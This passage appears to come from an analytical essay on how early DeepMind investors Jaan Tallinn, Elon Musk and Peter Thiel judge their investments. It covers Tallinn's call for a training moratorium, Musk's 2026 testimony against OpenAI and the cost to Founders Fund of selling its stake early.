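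This doubt weakens any strategy based on influence. Suppose an effort has an effect of size m, which is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Its expected value is pm − (1 − p)m, or (2p − 1)m. An effort with an effect of 10 and a 60% chance of being good has an expected value of 2, while one with an effect of 3 and a 90% chance of being good has an expected value of 2.4. When p is one half, the expected value is zero, however large the effect. So an investor gains nothing from more influence over a company unless he also knows how to use it for good. The same reasoning would apply to DeepMind shares, although Tallinn has not applied it to them in public.

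#### What he has said about DeepMind alone

Tallinn has said little about DeepMind itself, and his remarks are mostly mild. In 2024, when the Manifold host suggested he might be the world's greatest AI investor, he disagreed and said DeepMind and Anthropic were the two notable investments in his portfolio. In the online exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected the record, saying his role was smaller than described. He thinks Hassabis's plan to build a lead stopped working once OpenAI existed.

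Tallinn has "a lot of respect" for Hassabis. In April 2026 he said that much of Hassabis's effort must go into navigating Google's "Byzantine" internal politics. He also urged people to listen when Hassabis and Amodei called for some kind of slowdown, as both had done at Davos that January. Hassabis has since handed over DeepMind's daily management, and Nolan (2026) notes that his successor does not have a separate title as head of the laboratory. This fits Tallinn's picture of a careful man with limited control over his own laboratory. Despite his respect for Hassabis, Tallinn has left open whether it was wise to fund him.

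#### What he did differently at Anthropic

Tallinn had changed how he invested well before he declared Plan A a failure. He had a small stake in DeepMind and a seat on its board, but when he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, he turned down a board seat. He explained on Manifold in 2026 that he saw the seat as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, whom he trusted, to join the board instead. A director has to promote the company's success and would struggle to campaign for a halt to its main work. This conflict was milder when Tallinn joined DeepMind's board in December 2011, before he had co-founded either the institute or the Cambridge centre. Refusing the Anthropic seat kept him free to criticise the company but left him less involved in its decisions.

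#### A call to stop

Tallinn went further in a BBC interview, which *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported on 6 December. He expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. AI now helps to build more AI, and he said, "That process needs to stop." He wants a moratorium on training that would still let people use the current models. In April he had praised a company for holding back its own model. In December his example of a step in the right direction was the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

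Tallinn has a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic, which made him a billionaire according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Forbes.kz also reports that Amodei approached him while looking for investors in early 2021, whereas Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. If Forbes.kz is right, Anthropic was still looking for money, so it is a little less certain that Tallinn's investment only replaced money that others would have put in.

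The BBC noted that some critics see the industry's calls for rules as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead, while others dismiss stark predictions as product hype. A freeze would keep today's leaders, including Anthropic, ahead. But investors in Anthropic are largely paying for models it has not built yet, so a moratorium would probably cost Tallinn more than it earned him. His warning is therefore more likely to be sincere, though his forecast is no more likely to be accurate.

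### Musk's warnings about DeepMind

In June 2014 Musk said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. That November he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was progressing. He thought there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site.

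This is the closest Musk has come to saying that the investment worked, because he claimed to know something that outsiders did not. But his ten-year forecast was too early, as the period ended in November 2024 without an AI disaster of the kind he feared.

By 2016 Musk was worried about losing to DeepMind. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he tells Brockman that without the best people OpenAI will get "whipped by Deepmind". He may have deliberately set his estimate of DeepMind's chances high to hurry his colleagues, since he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In April 2016 he gave a calmer reason for founding OpenAI, saying that no single company or person should control such a powerful technology.

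In July 2020 Musk told The New York Times that DeepMind was his top concern in AI, because it was building a kind of AI that crushes all humans at all games. DeepMind's programs had by then beaten leading players at Go and the video game *StarCraft II*. But those wins were evidence of DeepMind's technical ability, not its intentions, and the system that changed the field that year was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI, whose board Musk had left in 2018, had described GPT-3 two months before the interview.

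### Musk's testimony in 2026

Musk testified on 28 April 2026 as the first witness in the trial of his suit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced the whole story of OpenAI to one insult from Larry Page. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people.

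Musk gave this account under oath. It matches Isaacson's version, but that version also seems to come largely from Musk, so the two count as one source.

The dates cast doubt on Musk's claim that the insult led to OpenAI. He accepted Altman's outline for the new laboratory on 24 June 2015. Metz and colleagues date the quarrel with Page to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and if the insult came then, it can't have been the reason OpenAI exists. If Isaacson's date of 2013 is right, the insult came first and may well have been on Musk's mind, but Altman was still the one who proposed the laboratory.

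Musk also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Sutskever gave his final agreement on 11 December 2015. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at a party about five months earlier and write that the friendship ended soon afterward. The two accounts are just about compatible, but they differ on why the friendship ended, and losing a leading researcher to a competitor is an ordinary reason for a quarrel.

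Google was probably the strongest company in AI at that time, partly because it had bought DeepMind, but it had competitors. Musk has claimed that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but his own emails suggest otherwise. In February 2016 Brockman told him that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

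#### His interest as an owner

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's argument that AI will kill everybody unless people keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. He did not have to explain further because SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law limits what a company may say before such a sale.

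OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk on this. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports Musk agreeing that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has the same problem. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business, not to for-profit AI itself. This position is coherent, but it leaves little of the safety argument against Google, because Google never claimed to be a charity.

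Savitt also suggested that Musk had tried to hire researchers away from OpenAI in 2017, while he owed it duties as a board member. The alleged conflict resembles his divided loyalties in 2015, when he hosted DeepMind's ethics and safety board.

An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk supported plans for a for-profit arm and sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether Musk's story about Page is true, because the jury did not have to decide that.

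In July 2026, Musk admitted that he had unintentionally sped up the AI race by backing OpenAI. He is not known to have said that he regrets buying DeepMind shares. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis discussed how the sale to Google inspired Musk and Altman to join forces.

### Thiel and Founders Fund

Neither Thiel nor his fund is known to have said whether they sold DeepMind too early or too cheaply. The clearest judgement of the price came in late 2012, when Thiel reportedly thought the company had become too expensive. The price Google paid little more than a year later proved him wrong. The fund still put a smaller sum into the series C and profited from it, but it could have bought far more.

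Other people have judged the fund more harshly. Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, writes that DeepMind's venture backers had "reneged" on their commitments, which left Hassabis stuck in January 2014. That date is too late, since DeepMind had already been talking to Google for months. Unless the fund had promised to lead the round, "reneged" is also a strong word for declining to lead but still investing.

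Thiel's later remarks are more about AI than the investment. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair about a DeepMind investor who joked, on leaving a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis because it was the last chance to save the human race. In June 2025 he told The New York Times that people should keep trying to build AI because the alternative was stagnation, which is close to what he had said in 2009. He was also among those who pledged money to OpenAI when it launched in December 2015, so he had evidently not lost interest in AGI when his fund sold its DeepMind shares.

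#### The cost of selling early

Founders Fund's 27.4% was worth about $178 million at the sale. Suppose DeepMind had stayed independent and sold new shares in five more rounds, each time giving new investors 20% of the company. If the fund bought none of them, its stake would have shrunk to 27.4% × 0.8⁵, or about 9%. DeepMind would then have had to be worth about $2 billion for the fund to do as well as it did by selling.

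Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars. If DeepMind had reached even $100 billion, a 9% stake would have been worth $9 billion. A 2% chance of that outcome would have been enough to make holding as good a bet as selling, ignoring the value of having the money sooner.

The calculation makes holding the shares look better than it was, because it assumes that DeepMind would have found five sets of new backers when it had just failed to fill one round. The fund also had to return money to its own backers within a limited time, and could invest the proceeds elsewhere. Still, a fund that believed in AGI as early as Thiel did gave up a great deal by selling in 2014. Nosek, who had tried to prevent Google from buying DeepMind, may have understood this better than his partners.

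### What each man counts as success

Tallinn judges AI companies by whether they act on the dangers they acknowledge, and whether a worried investor can make them do so. DeepMind's history supports his pessimism, since no decision there is known to have changed at an investor's request. His verdict is also the easiest to trust, because he has a fortune in Anthropic and would find it convenient to believe that investing in careful companies works, yet he says it isn't enough.

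Musk cares most about who controls AI. Google's refusal to give DeepMind's founders the independence they wanted also partly supports his view. But he feared that one company would get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, and that has not happened. Tallinn said in April 2026 that the leading companies are not very far apart. Musk can take some credit for that through OpenAI. His judgment of Google also serves his interests, since he owns a competitor.

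The same result is a failure by Tallinn's standard, because he now wants governments to stop the competition that Musk wanted as protection against Google.

Thiel wanted a profit and faster progress towards AGI, and he got both. He has less reason than the other two investors to call the investment a mistake, unless he regrets selling so soon.
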